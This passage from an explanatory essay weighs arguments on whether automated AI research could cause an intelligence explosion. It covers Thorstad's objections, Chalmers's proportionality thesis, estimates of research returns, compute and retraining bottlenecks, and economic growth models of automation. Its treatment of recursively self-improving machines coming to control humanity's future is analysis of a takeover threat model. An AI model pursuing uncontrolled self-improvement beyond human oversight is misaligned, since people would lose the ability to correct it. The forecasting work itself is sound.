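The knee is hard to locate because, as Kelly showed, the apparent bend in an exponential moves whenever someone redraws the chart. A curve can therefore look explosive whether it has covered 13% of the way to its ceiling or a millionth. Another commenter under Felten's first post, Kevin Kenny, noted that many natural processes that look exponential are really logistic and give almost no warning of the slowdown until it is close. Kenny's point supports Modis's belief that there is a ceiling but undermines his estimate of how high it is.

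Modis also draws on historical evidence. He collected the major turning points of cosmic and human history and fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to them. According to Modis, the exponential implied more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he revisited the forecast with twenty more years of data and reported that the exponential had predicted milestones for 2008, 2015 and 2018, none of which had appeared. The logistic curve puts the next milestone around 2033, and he suggests it could be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

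This counts against the particular exponential he tested. It is much weaker evidence about AI research, because his curve covers every kind of change since the beginning of the universe and depends on someone's judgment of what counts as a milestone. A logistic curve for all of history could also contain a steep, much shorter rise in one technology.

Ord expects AI progress to level off too, but he lists several ceilings that could lie at very different heights. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best program for the same chip. Training data may lack information about some subjects, particularly those that people find hard to put into words. An intelligence explosion might also stall earlier because of some weakness in the AI system that began it. Discussions of the idea often assume that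 the explosion would continue to the limits of intelligence itself, but Ord thinks it might stop significantly lower.

### Thorstad's case for an early slowdown

The philosopher David Thorstad offers a more thorough argument that doesn't rely on infinity. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) takes the hypothesis to be that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until the machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and in control of humanity's future. Thorstad accepts that this is physically possible but doubts that growth would stay fast for long enough. The speed of growth matters as well as the size of the gain, since a thousandfold gain takes almost 350 years at 2% a year but only 20 years if intelligence doubles every two years.

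Thorstad first argues that sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth across many orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim, so it deserves little credence without strong evidence. One reader of *Summary*, an online digest of the paper, replied that long-run economic history already looks hyperbolic, as Roodman found, and that expecting an old pattern to continue is hardly extraordinary. But the early part of that pattern depends on guesswork and recent growth doesn't fit it, so Thorstad is entitled to ask for evidence about AI itself.

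Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem itself, whoever is working on it.

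He uses the chip figures against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose model of an intelligence explosion reaches a thousandfold gain within 17.9 months and infinity at 18. The model divides the design effort put into improving a system by "recalcitrance", the effort that each further unit of intelligence requires. Bostrom assumed that a roughly constant design effort had doubled the power of computers every 18 months, and inferred that recalcitrance had been falling. But Harris explains in *Summary*, a short account of the paper for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, that the effort had been growing enormously.

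Thorstad is right about the history, but his correction doesn't remove the acceleration. An eighteenfold rise in research effort is about four doublings. Over the same 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, at one doubling every two years. Each doubling of effort therefore came with roughly five doublings of the transistor count. In the standard model of automated research, any ratio above one is enough for growth to accelerate once the product supplies the research labour. This ratio isn't an estimate for AI software, because chips never supplied the labour for their own design and they need factories as well as researchers. But it does show that ideas can become much harder to find without preventing an acceleration.

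The thousandfold example works the same way. Each doubling of software quality makes further improvement about 2.01 times as hard, but it also doubles the labour, which speeds up research by a factor of 2.64, so the growth rate still rises by 31%. The same reader of *Summary* made the general point that progress can accelerate even if every doubling is harder than the last.

Bottlenecks are a more serious problem. Thorstad notes that if nine-tenths of a process can run faster and one-tenth can't, the whole can never run more than ten times as fast. In AI development, the slow part might be mining materials, building factories or generating electricity. But Ord considers even a tenfold speed-up dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else about the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of the progress people would have made alone, and institutions might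 be unable to keep up.

Thorstad's fourth reason is physical constraints, which he expects to slow growth well before it reaches the ultimate limits of matter. Packing more transistors into a chip makes it harder to cool, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Engineers may find ways around these problems, but he expects growth to slow while they look, and perhaps afterwards. This is plausible for hardware, but it is a weaker objection to a feedback loop that improves software on existing chips.

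### Does more computing produce only a little more intelligence?

The last of the five reasons also appears in Felten's second post, where it is his best argument. Over more than thirty years, chess programs' Elo ratings rose almost linearly, while computing power and chess algorithms both improved exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, a machine's rate of progress in design rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence. Intelligence then grows like t log t, barely faster than linearly, and there is no explosion. Felten admitted that nobody can know whether machine design works like this, though he found it very plausible.

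Thorstad extends the argument by citing Thompson and colleagues' survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, exponentially more computing power brought only linear gains in performance. He adds that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a roughly 33-million-fold increase, and that few people would say computers had become 33 million times as intelligent.

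How fast the growth looks depends on the scale, however. Elo is logarithmic, so the same straight line is exponential growth in the odds of winning. A defender of the explosion can't choose a scale just because it shows faster growth, and Thorstad reasonably asks which notion of intelligence would make the larger numbers meaningful.

One answer is to measure research labour instead of intelligence, as the standard model does. The loop then requires only a measure of how much the extra labour speeds up research. This avoids the chess argument, but the resulting prediction is weaker, because it involves a vast number of human-level researchers rather than a machine far beyond any human mind.

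### How long must the improvement last?

In *The Singularity*, published several years before Felten wrote, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) separates the finite claim from the infinite one. In the loose sense of "singularity", rapid technological change has unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers adopts a moderate sense, which is Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not it goes to infinity. He expects physics to prevent the infinite version, but he thinks speed and intelligence could still go far beyond the human level in a relatively short time, because human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits.

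Chalmers's argument depends on what he calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Harris writes that the thesis would have to be true at every point for the argument to work. But Chalmers allows that it may fail eventually, and requires it only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence, perhaps a hundred. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, and each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough to reach it.

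Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious threat to the thesis. In his example, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. The total improvement from that series never exceeds 21%, even after infinitely many generations. But suppose the gain shrinks more slowly:

| Each gain, compared with the one before | First three gains | Final level, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
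| Half as large | 10%, 5%, 2.5% | 1.21 times |
| 10% smaller | 10%, 9%, 8.1% | 2.7 times |
| 1% smaller | 10%, 9.9%, 9.8% | About 17,000 times |

All three series have diminishing returns and a finite ceiling. The last one passes a hundredfold gain after 65 generations instead of 49. Thorstad is right that small losses compound over many cycles, but whether they compound quickly enough to prevent an explosion depends on their size.

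Chalmers offers little evidence that returns stay high beyond the case of Alan Turing. He says a fairly small advantage in design ability over an average person let Turing design a computer, where the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also objects that it confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, because some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and yet designed no computers. Both objections succeed. Chalmers shows that a finite explosion is coherent, but he gives almost no reason to expect the first 49 generations to go as well as he supposes. He thinks the most likely obstacle is that people, or the AI systems themselves, will choose not to build more capable successors.

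Another dispute is about why the growth has to be "sustained". A reader of *Summary* asked why a few days of explosive growth wouldn't be enough. The answer was that a brief acceleration would resemble population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history comparable to crossing a black hole's event horizon. The reader replied that the break comes when people are no longer the most intelligent agents in the world, however growth proceeds after that. On this view, the growth needed depends on how far AI is from surpassing human intelligence when the acceleration begins. If AI is already close, growth with a modest ceiling may be enough.

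### Weak and strong versions of the hypothesis

Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson use a similar idea to answer the philosophical critics in *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025). They describe the hypothesis as a period of rapid technological progress after AI systems become able to contribute to AI research, and they separate a weak version from a strong one. The versions differ in how much growth they require. Neither involves infinity, so this is not the weak/strong distinction drawn in the 2020 paper. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety as the strong one, that the arguments for it are considerably more forceful, and that the critics' objections are much weaker against it. They also use a mathematical model and evidence about progress in machine learning to defend strong growth assumptions.

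*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, part of the same debate, takes a similar position. It concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but argues that recursive self-improvement could credibly change what AI models can do quickly enough and by enough to matter for safety.

Requiring less and less growth while keeping the hypothesis's name is risky, since the hypothesis becomes easier to defend partly by predicting less, and Thorstad's paper argues against the version with machines orders of magnitude beyond people. But the weaker claim is not a retreat from infinity, which Good, Chalmers and Ord never needed, and it could still be wrong. It fails if returns fall so quickly that automated research levels off after a gain of 21%, or even after a tenfold gain spread over several years. If research slows down only after a thousandfold gain in a year and a half, the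 growth was explosive, even if the curve flattens a month later. Which of these happens depends on how high the ceiling is and when growth begins to slow, and the proof that progress stays finite determines neither.

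## How much could AI research speed up without a singularity?

Some predictions that AI will speed up its own development do not involve an explosion. The table ranks four claims of finite speedup, starting with the one that requires the weakest feedback between AI and research.

| Claim | Growth rate | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed-up | A fixed multiple of what people alone would achieve | AI does the same research faster |
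| Faster exponential | Rises to a higher level and stays there | Equal gains from rounds of fixed length, or a steadily growing supply of chips |
| Several shortening doublings | Keeps rising over a limited range | A returns ratio r above 1 over that range |
| Explosion that levels off | Keeps rising until software is orders of magnitude better, then falls | r above 1 over a long range, and a high ceiling |

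If people alone would have kept progress exponential, a constant speed-up produces a faster exponential. A constant speed-up differs from a faster exponential if human research was going to slow down. With Ord's tenfold speed-up, in which each year brings a decade of human progress, the slowdown would arrive ten times sooner, whereas a faster exponential would continue without slowing down.

A claim near the top of the table can still predict more progress than one near the bottom. Suppose software efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months, as at the start of Li and colleagues' illustrative curve. A constant tenfold speed-up would produce almost 27 doublings in the first year, multiplying efficiency by about 100 million. Li and colleagues' curve accelerates toward infinity but multiplies efficiency by only 26 in that year.

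### From human speed to machine speed

All four claims could describe parts of the same history. Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might pass through these phases:

1. Before automation, AI improves exponentially at a speed set by human researchers.
2. AI takes over more and more of the research, and each round of improvement takes less time. The growth rate climbs, so the curve is super-exponential.
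3. The rounds reach their minimum length. Each one still improves AI by the same proportion, so growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
4. AI approaches a ceiling, and the curve bends into an S-shape.

Suppose each round of research doubles the quality of the software. The first round takes 4.5 months, and automation makes each later round 10% shorter until rounds last one month. Reaching that speed takes about three years, during which the software doubles 15 times. People alone would have managed eight doublings in that time. After that, the software doubles every month. If it can improve at most a millionfold, which is 20 doublings, the monthly doubling lasts only five months.

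The third phase requires both a minimum round length and the same proportional gain from each round. In Li and colleagues' model with a fixed delay, the gains grow from round to round whenever r is above 1, and progress keeps accelerating until it meets another limit. If each round adds a fixed amount, growth becomes linear. Ord finds equal proportional gains quite plausible but allows for other patterns.

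Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, suggest that politics could keep growth steady. During the COVID pandemic, many countries tightened restrictions when infections rose and relaxed them when infections fell, so for long periods each infected person passed the virus to about one other person. People might similarly slow AI research whenever it began to accelerate, and remove the barriers whenever progress seemed too slow.

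### How large would the first jump be?

Full automation would enlarge the research workforce before any feedback took place. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate by how much. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Their estimate has three steps:

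1. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model produces.
2. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in attempts of up to eight hours. This stands in for one researcher's working day.
3. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers. Allowing for an error of a factor of ten either way gives a range from 2 million to 200 million.

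Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers, so even the lowest figure is roughly a thousandfold increase. The calculation assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems.

It is much harder to say how far such a workforce would speed up research. Chan and colleagues' central estimate of λ, the exponent on research labour, is 1.40. If that held over the whole range, a thousandfold workforce would make research about 16,000 times as fast, though Chan and colleagues don't predict this. Their calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out the first jump, and they warn that the standard model may fail for enormous amounts of labour. Economists have tested that model mainly against growth of a few per cent a year.

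Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, treat the initial speed-up as a separate variable, with a central estimate of eightfold. If the workforce grew a thousandfold, an eightfold speed-up would imply a λ of only about 0.3 over that range.

An initial speed-up could matter even if progress then slowed. Eth and Davidson imagine that full automation cuts software's doubling time to one month, and that r is 0.7. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The software becomes about 30 times as good in a little under a year. They very roughly estimate current progress at 64-fold a year, including gains from more and better chips, so they regard this "fizzle" as comparable to today's pace.

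Their more extreme example starts with a doubling time of three days and an r of 0.9. The first year yields about five years of progress at today's rate, the second yields one and a half, and the third yields about one. So progress can speed up a lot even when r is below 1, but the speed-up fades if the stock of chips is fixed.

### How do researchers estimate r?

The returns ratio, r, also applies to human researchers, so people can estimate it before AI does all the work. They count how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research effort so far. The research group Epoch did this for image recognition. It compared software efficiency, which doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, with the number of people publishing on computer vision and deep learning. Eth and Davidson collect Epoch's results for several fields and add a rough estimate for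 algorithms in general.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by the data needed | 1.6 |
| Solving large logical formulas | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to frontier AI. They give little weight to the last figure, which comes from dividing a typical annual improvement of 28% by the roughly 7% annual growth in programming jobs and computer science degrees. They report a preliminary Epoch analysis in which r was at least as high for language models as for image recognition.

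Chan and colleagues rely on a 2025 study of three AI subfields by Ho and Whitfill. Its central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% ranges are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last lies entirely above 1. This evidence makes acceleration more likely than not if the standard model is right and nothing else gets in the way, but it is far too imprecise to rule out a fizzle.

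Another limitation is that most of these studies measure how much computing it takes to train a system to a given standard. The feedback loop depends on the size of the AI workforce, which in turn depends on how much computing it takes to run a system. OpenAI found that in image recognition, training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15. Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows how similar r is under the two measures.

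### From returns to speed

The averages across the three subfields are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which Li and colleagues reused for their curve. Chan and colleagues calculate that, with a first doubling of 4.5 months, the growth rate of software quality rises tenfold in about 17 months. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

Chan and colleagues say the model breaks down before it reaches infinity, because researchers must solve some problems one after another and hardware speed is limited. The scenario needs only nine doublings, so it is an example of the third claim in the ranking. It supports the fourth claim only if r stays above 1 for much longer.

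The estimate of seventeen months depends heavily on λ. When research labour and software both grow at steady rates, an economist can calculate r from those rates, but not λ. Yet for a given r, a smaller λ makes the acceleration much weaker. The next table uses Chan and colleagues' starting point, a first doubling of 4.5 months.

| r | λ | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Doublings until growth is ten times as fast | Time this takes |
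|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 1.40 | 76% as long | 8.5 | 17 months |
| 1.39 | 1.0 | 82% as long | 12 | 23 months |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 89% as long | 20 | 3 years |
| 1.39 | 0.3 | 94% as long | 40 | 6 years |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 97% as long | 66 | 10 years |

In Jones's theory of research, λ is at most 1, which excludes the first row. In the last two rows, growth becomes ten times as fast only after the software has improved about a trillionfold and 10^20-fold, respectively, and the software could easily reach its limit before then. If the first jump made research eight times as fast, all the times in the table would shrink to an eighth, but the number of doublings would stay the same. A small λ therefore makes a large first jump with little acceleration afterwards more likely.

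Davidson and Houlden account for uncertainty about the first jump, r and the ceiling by running their model many times with different values for each. Their median for r is 1.2. They think it somewhat more likely than not that, once AI automates AI research, three years of progress will happen in one year. They give only about a 20% chance to more than ten years of progress in less than one year. A jump followed by steady growth could fulfil either forecast, since both are about the amount of progress.

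The ceiling is the most speculative part of their model, which lowers r gradually towards zero as software approaches its limits. To estimate those limits, they asked various people how, and by how much, efficiency might improve beyond that of the human brain. In a comment under the paper, one of its authors accepts that the true uncertainty is "way bigger" than the model allows, and that a wider range would make really dramatic explosions more likely. It should also make explosions that stall early more likely. The ceiling matters little to the forecast of three years of progress in one year, but it could matter a great deal to a forecast of decades of progress in one burst.

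Other technologies can strengthen the loop. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes super-exponential if these two feedbacks together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating only 5% of research in other sectors makes the model reach infinity within six years.

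The equations fail after six years. Adding a fixed delay to the loop removes the infinity but not the acceleration, as Li and colleagues showed for the simpler model. The simulation therefore supports the two lower claims in the ranking for some part of those six years, but it doesn't show how much progress would come before the model stopped being accurate.

Tom Davidson is an author of all four papers behind these estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from four separate groups.

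### Are ideas getting harder to find too quickly?

Thorstad objected that ideas get harder to find, as the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in chip making, agriculture and drug development. But β already measures this difficulty, so any estimate of r includes it. The remaining dispute is whether the estimates of r are too high.

Chan and colleagues give a good reason to think that estimates of r are too high. The computing power available to AI researchers grew rapidly during the period these studies cover, and some software improvements, such as the transformer (the design behind modern language models), are valuable only at large scale. The estimates may therefore credit researchers with gains that needed more chips, and r would be lower if the stock of chips were fixed.

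Other errors make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, including better use of tools. The standard model also counts researchers without regard to their ability, though even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. If better software produces more capable researchers as well as more of them, r could be higher than the data suggest. Counting people who publish papers can bias the estimate in either direction, depending on which fields the count includes.

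Diminishing returns can keep even a constant speed-up from lasting. If a company makes its research workforce ten times as large, and the workforce then grows at its old pace, software improves faster at first, but growth returns to its old rate as ideas get harder to find. With r at 1.39, the software stays 4.6 doublings, or about 21 months of progress, ahead of where it would have been. Progress would stay ten times as fast only if the workforce also grew ten times as fast.

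An r below 1 can still allow a faster exponential if the supply of chips keeps growing. If r = 0.7, doubling the chips doubles the AI workforce, which eventually brings 0.7 doublings of software. Better software enlarges the workforce again and brings another 0.49 doublings, then 0.34, and so on. The total is 0.7/(1 − 0.7), or 2.3 doublings of software for each doubling of chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware gets 1.5 times as good for its price each year while spending on it rises 2.5-fold, which together give about 1.9 doublings of chips a year. If all this continued, software would settle at roughly 4.4 doublings a year, compared with 2.7 at a doubling time of 4.5 months.

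Companies may also use their AI workforce for other things, such as serving customers. Li and colleagues show that if the share of effort going to research falls as AI improves, r must be further above 1 to produce an explosion. With Chan and colleagues' central values, halving that share each time the software gets ten times as good is enough to stop the acceleration.

### Are there enough chips for experiments?

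AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a workforce of millions on a fixed stock of chips might spend most of its time waiting for results. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Whitfill and Wu as the main evidence on this point. The limited data suggest that software alone cannot cause an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

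Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute each experiment needs. The strength of this reply depends on whether experiments must grow along with frontier models. Suppose training becomes twice as efficient. A company can now run twice as many experiments of the old size on the same chips. But it can also train a frontier model as though it had twice as many chips. If an experiment is informative only at, say, a hundredth of the frontier model's scale, every experiment must grow as well, and the company can run no more of them than before.

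Chan and colleagues reply instead that researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and that further research could improve these predictions. They add that some advances might not need experiments at all, but conclude that nobody has the data to settle the question. This seems right, and it makes limited computing power a more serious objection than diminishing returns, because the historical estimates of r come from a period when chips were becoming much more plentiful.

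If experiments did have to grow with the frontier, ever-shorter doubling times and an explosion would be unlikely without more chips, but AI could still speed up research by a constant factor by choosing experiments better. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will work. A laboratory that now learns something useful from one experiment in ten could become at most ten times as fast by running only the useful ones.

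### How much does retraining slow the loop?

Training a frontier model can take three months or more. If AI researchers improved only when a new model was ready, there could be at most four generations a year. The speed of progress would still depend on how much each generation improved.

Software now doubles every 4.5 months, or about 2.7 times a year. With three-month training runs, four new models could come out each year. If each brought two doublings, progress would be three times as fast as today. Training runs of this length are therefore compatible with the weaker claims of a finite speed-up, but a tenfold speed-up would require each model to be about a hundred times as good as the last.

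Researchers have proposed two ways around the delay. One is to keep improving the same model after its initial training, for example by training it further on particular skills. Chan and colleagues consider this possible but do not know how much it can improve a model.

The other is to make training faster, which Eth and Davidson think could happen repeatedly. A company that doubles its training efficiency can train an equally good model in half the time, or a better model in the same time, but it cannot get the full benefit of both. If it splits four doublings equally, two shorten a three-month run to about three weeks and the other two improve the model. Retraining then slows the acceleration without stopping it. Ord expects training time to reach a minimum eventually, at which point rounds would stop getting shorter and the machine-speed exponential would begin.

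### What if AI can't do all of the work?

In Thorstad's bottleneck, a tenth of the work cannot go any faster, which still allows a constant speed-up of almost tenfold. Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. As the slow part shrinks from a tenth of the work to a hundredth, the limit rises from tenfold to a hundredfold. Chan and colleagues regard this as indirect evidence, since nobody has measured which tasks will stay difficult to automate or how much they will slow the rest.

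A shortage of training data could limit what the improved systems are good at. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028, internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can instead generate their own attempts and learn from which ones succeed. AI research suits this method fairly well, because an AI system can often test quickly whether a change helped. Biology is harder, because the feedback may come from slow and expensive experiments.

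The research loop could therefore accelerate while other abilities lagged behind. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would let current types of AI master every field, especially those in which no algorithm can judge the quality of an answer. Genewein and colleagues leave open how efficiency translates into ability. New capabilities might grow in proportion to effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as extra chips. But if they grow like chess ratings, which rose linearly while computing power grew exponentially, Ord's faster exponential growth would look from outside like steady progress at a higher speed.

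## Would the rest of technology and the economy speed up too?

For a thousandfold gain in AI software to enlarge the economy, AI systems would first have to turn their research labour into inventions in fields such as medicine, energy and manufacturing. People or machines would then have to build and use those inventions on a scale that raises total output. Both steps include work that additional AI research labour does little to speed up, such as waiting to see whether patients recover.

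### A century of progress in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They start by comparing the human research workforce, which grows by about 4% a year, with the AI one, which could grow 25-fold a year. That is because running an AI model of a given ability gets about ten times cheaper each year, and the computing power available for running models grows 2.5-fold. If AI began by contributing 1% as much research as people do and its contribution grew 25-fold a year, it would overtake the human contribution in about 17 months.

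The trends may not last, so MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a conservative scenario. In it, once AI research effort matches human research effort, the largest training runs stop growing, there is no software feedback loop, and AI research effort grows only fivefold a year. That is still a ten-millionfold increase over the decade.

To find out how much they need, they apply the standard model of research to technology in general, with λ = 0.75 for the returns to research effort and β = 2.4 for how fast ideas get harder to find.

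1. The returns ratio is 0.75/2.4, or 0.31, so with effort growing 4% a year, technology grows 1.25% a year, or about 3.5-fold in a century.
2. Fitting that century into a decade requires growth of 12.5% a year. Because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, a tenfold jump in the growth rate takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5 times the effort.
3. Ideas then get harder to find ten times as quickly, so effort must grow by 40% a year to keep up the pace. Over ten years, this adds a factor of 29.
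4. Multiplying 21.5 by 29 gives a total increase of roughly 620-fold.

The conservative scenario provides far more than this, and MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that it would bring over 300 years of progress in the decade. But the returns ratio for technology in general is well below most estimates for AI software, so better technology would not sustain the acceleration by itself. Cheaper AI and more plentiful chips would have to keep expanding the research workforce.

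Research also takes equipment and physical labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse account for this by treating thinking as 70% of research, which is roughly labour's share of research spending. If the physical inputs stay fixed, the initial jump in thinking must be 80-fold instead of 21.5-fold. They generously round up the total requirement to 10,000-fold, which is still a thousandth of what the conservative scenario provides. But their formula assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment, which implies that infinitely many AI researchers sharing one fixed laboratory would make infinitely fast progress. The main objection to a century of progress in a decade is that extra thinking can rarely replace equipment without limit.

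### One task becomes infinitely fast

Suppose a carpenter spends an hour cutting the wood for each chair and another hour assembling it. If a machine takes over the cutting, the carpenter can spend the whole day on assembly, as long as there is no wait for cut wood.

| Speed of cutting | Hours per chair | Chairs in an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 2 | 4 |
| 10 times faster | 1.1 | 7.3 |
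| 100 times faster | 1.01 | 7.9 |
| Infinitely fast | 1 | 8 |

Making half of the work infinitely fast only doubles the output. Thorstad's tenfold limit comes from the same calculation with a tenth of the work left at its original speed. So even if AI research became infinitely fast, economic output would stay finite as long as it also depended on something slower.

Economists describe how easily one kind of work can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If σ is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of one input can raise output without limit. If σ is below 1, every task is a "weak link", and the scarce tasks limit the total however plentiful the others become. Suppose tasks that make up a share s of all costs become infinitely productive and nothing else changes. As Jones and Tonetti show in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), output then rises by a factor of

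(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

When s and σ are both one half, the factor is 2, as in the workshop. The next table applies the formula to larger and smaller parts of the economy.

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of output | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Half of all paid labour, a third of output | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
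| Half of the economy | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% of the economy | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3 as their main value. They treat the second row as roughly representing AI doing all the work that a person could do remotely on a computer. Infinite productivity in those tasks would raise output by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3, but would more than triple it at σ = 0.75.

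In this formula, a century of progress in a decade also depends heavily on how easily thinking can replace laboratories (σ). If thinking is 70% of research and σ is 0.5, even infinite thinking raises research effort only 3.3-fold and makes progress about 2.5 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up requires σ to be at least 0.72, unless the laboratories grow too. MacAskill and Moorhouse also acknowledge in a footnote that if extra researchers gradually run out of work they can do in parallel, the case for a century in a decade "no longer seems clear".

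### Growth when people still do some of the work

William Baumol observed in the 1960s that industries with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy. Their products get so cheap that people spend more of their income on things that are still hard to produce, such as many services. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Aghion and colleagues combine this effect with automation. In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, so the economy approaches full automation without ever reaching it.

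The result is steady growth, so automation can continue for a very long time without an explosion. If σ is 0.5 and machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output eventually grows by about 2% a year. After a century, machines do nearly two-thirds of the tasks that people did at the start, yet growth has not accelerated. Workers still keep about two-thirds of all income, because the few tasks they still do become so valuable.

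Jones and Tonetti try to measure this process in the United States. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than workers have at theirs. If machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, American private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth between then and 2023. Growth has come mostly from giving machines more tasks, and secondarily from improving machines at the tasks they already did.

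They then simulate two futures in which automation also speeds up research. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth rises from about 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than with constant growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people.

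This infinity, like those in earlier models, is not a forecast, but the simulation shows how the remaining human tasks slow growth. The simulation takes about 40 years to reach infinity, while a single growth law with the same starting growth and overall feedback would take about 23.

If machines can never do the last 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve at those tasks. In the slower simulation, however, this future looks the same for 75 years as one in which machines eventually do everything, so during that time people could not tell from growth statistics alone which future they were in.

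The exact dates are unreliable. The paper is a draft, and its title page says the numbers may change. Jones and Tonetti also asked ChatGPT to judge when machines had taken over each task. If automation was actually half as fast as ChatGPT reported, their estimate of the machines' advantage in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. These figures affect the forecasts but not the argument about weak links.

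### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), Nobel laureate economist William Nordhaus searched American data for early signs of explosive growth. He defines a singularity as economic growth above 20% a year, so nothing has to become infinite. In his model, information technology improves quickly and the result depends on σ. If σ is below 1, faster computers eventually make no difference to growth. If σ is 1.25 and the technology improves by 10% a year, growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years.

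He derived seven signs that such an explosion should produce:

| Expected sign | American data up to about 2014 |
|---|---|
| Consumers spend a rising share on goods whose prices fall fastest | Slightly the opposite |
| Productivity growth accelerates | No, it declined slightly |
| Owners of capital receive a rising share of income | Yes, by almost half a percentage point a year after 2000 |
| Capital goods get cheaper at an accelerating rate | No |
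| The capital stock rapidly outgrows output | No |
| Information technology and intellectual property become a larger share of capital | Yes, but slowly |
| Wage growth accelerates | No, it slowed after 2000 |

If the two positive trends continued, the singularity would be a century or more away. This is good evidence that no explosion was under way by 2014. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if AI later became able to replace researchers, because that would change the trends Nordhaus extended. In his own model, growth also continues for decades before anything dramatic happens, so the early signs of a singularity could be faint. He offered the tests as a scoreboard that economists could keep updating, and they are more useful for that than for predicting when a singularity will happen.

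### Could machines do the slow tasks too?

A task is a weak link only until a machine can do it well. Jones and Tonetti accept this, since growth in their faster simulation explodes once machines have taken over the last tasks. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how soon that happens. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that growth accelerates only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor finds much of Jones's analysis sensible but expects earlier automation and growth of at least 30% by 2040.

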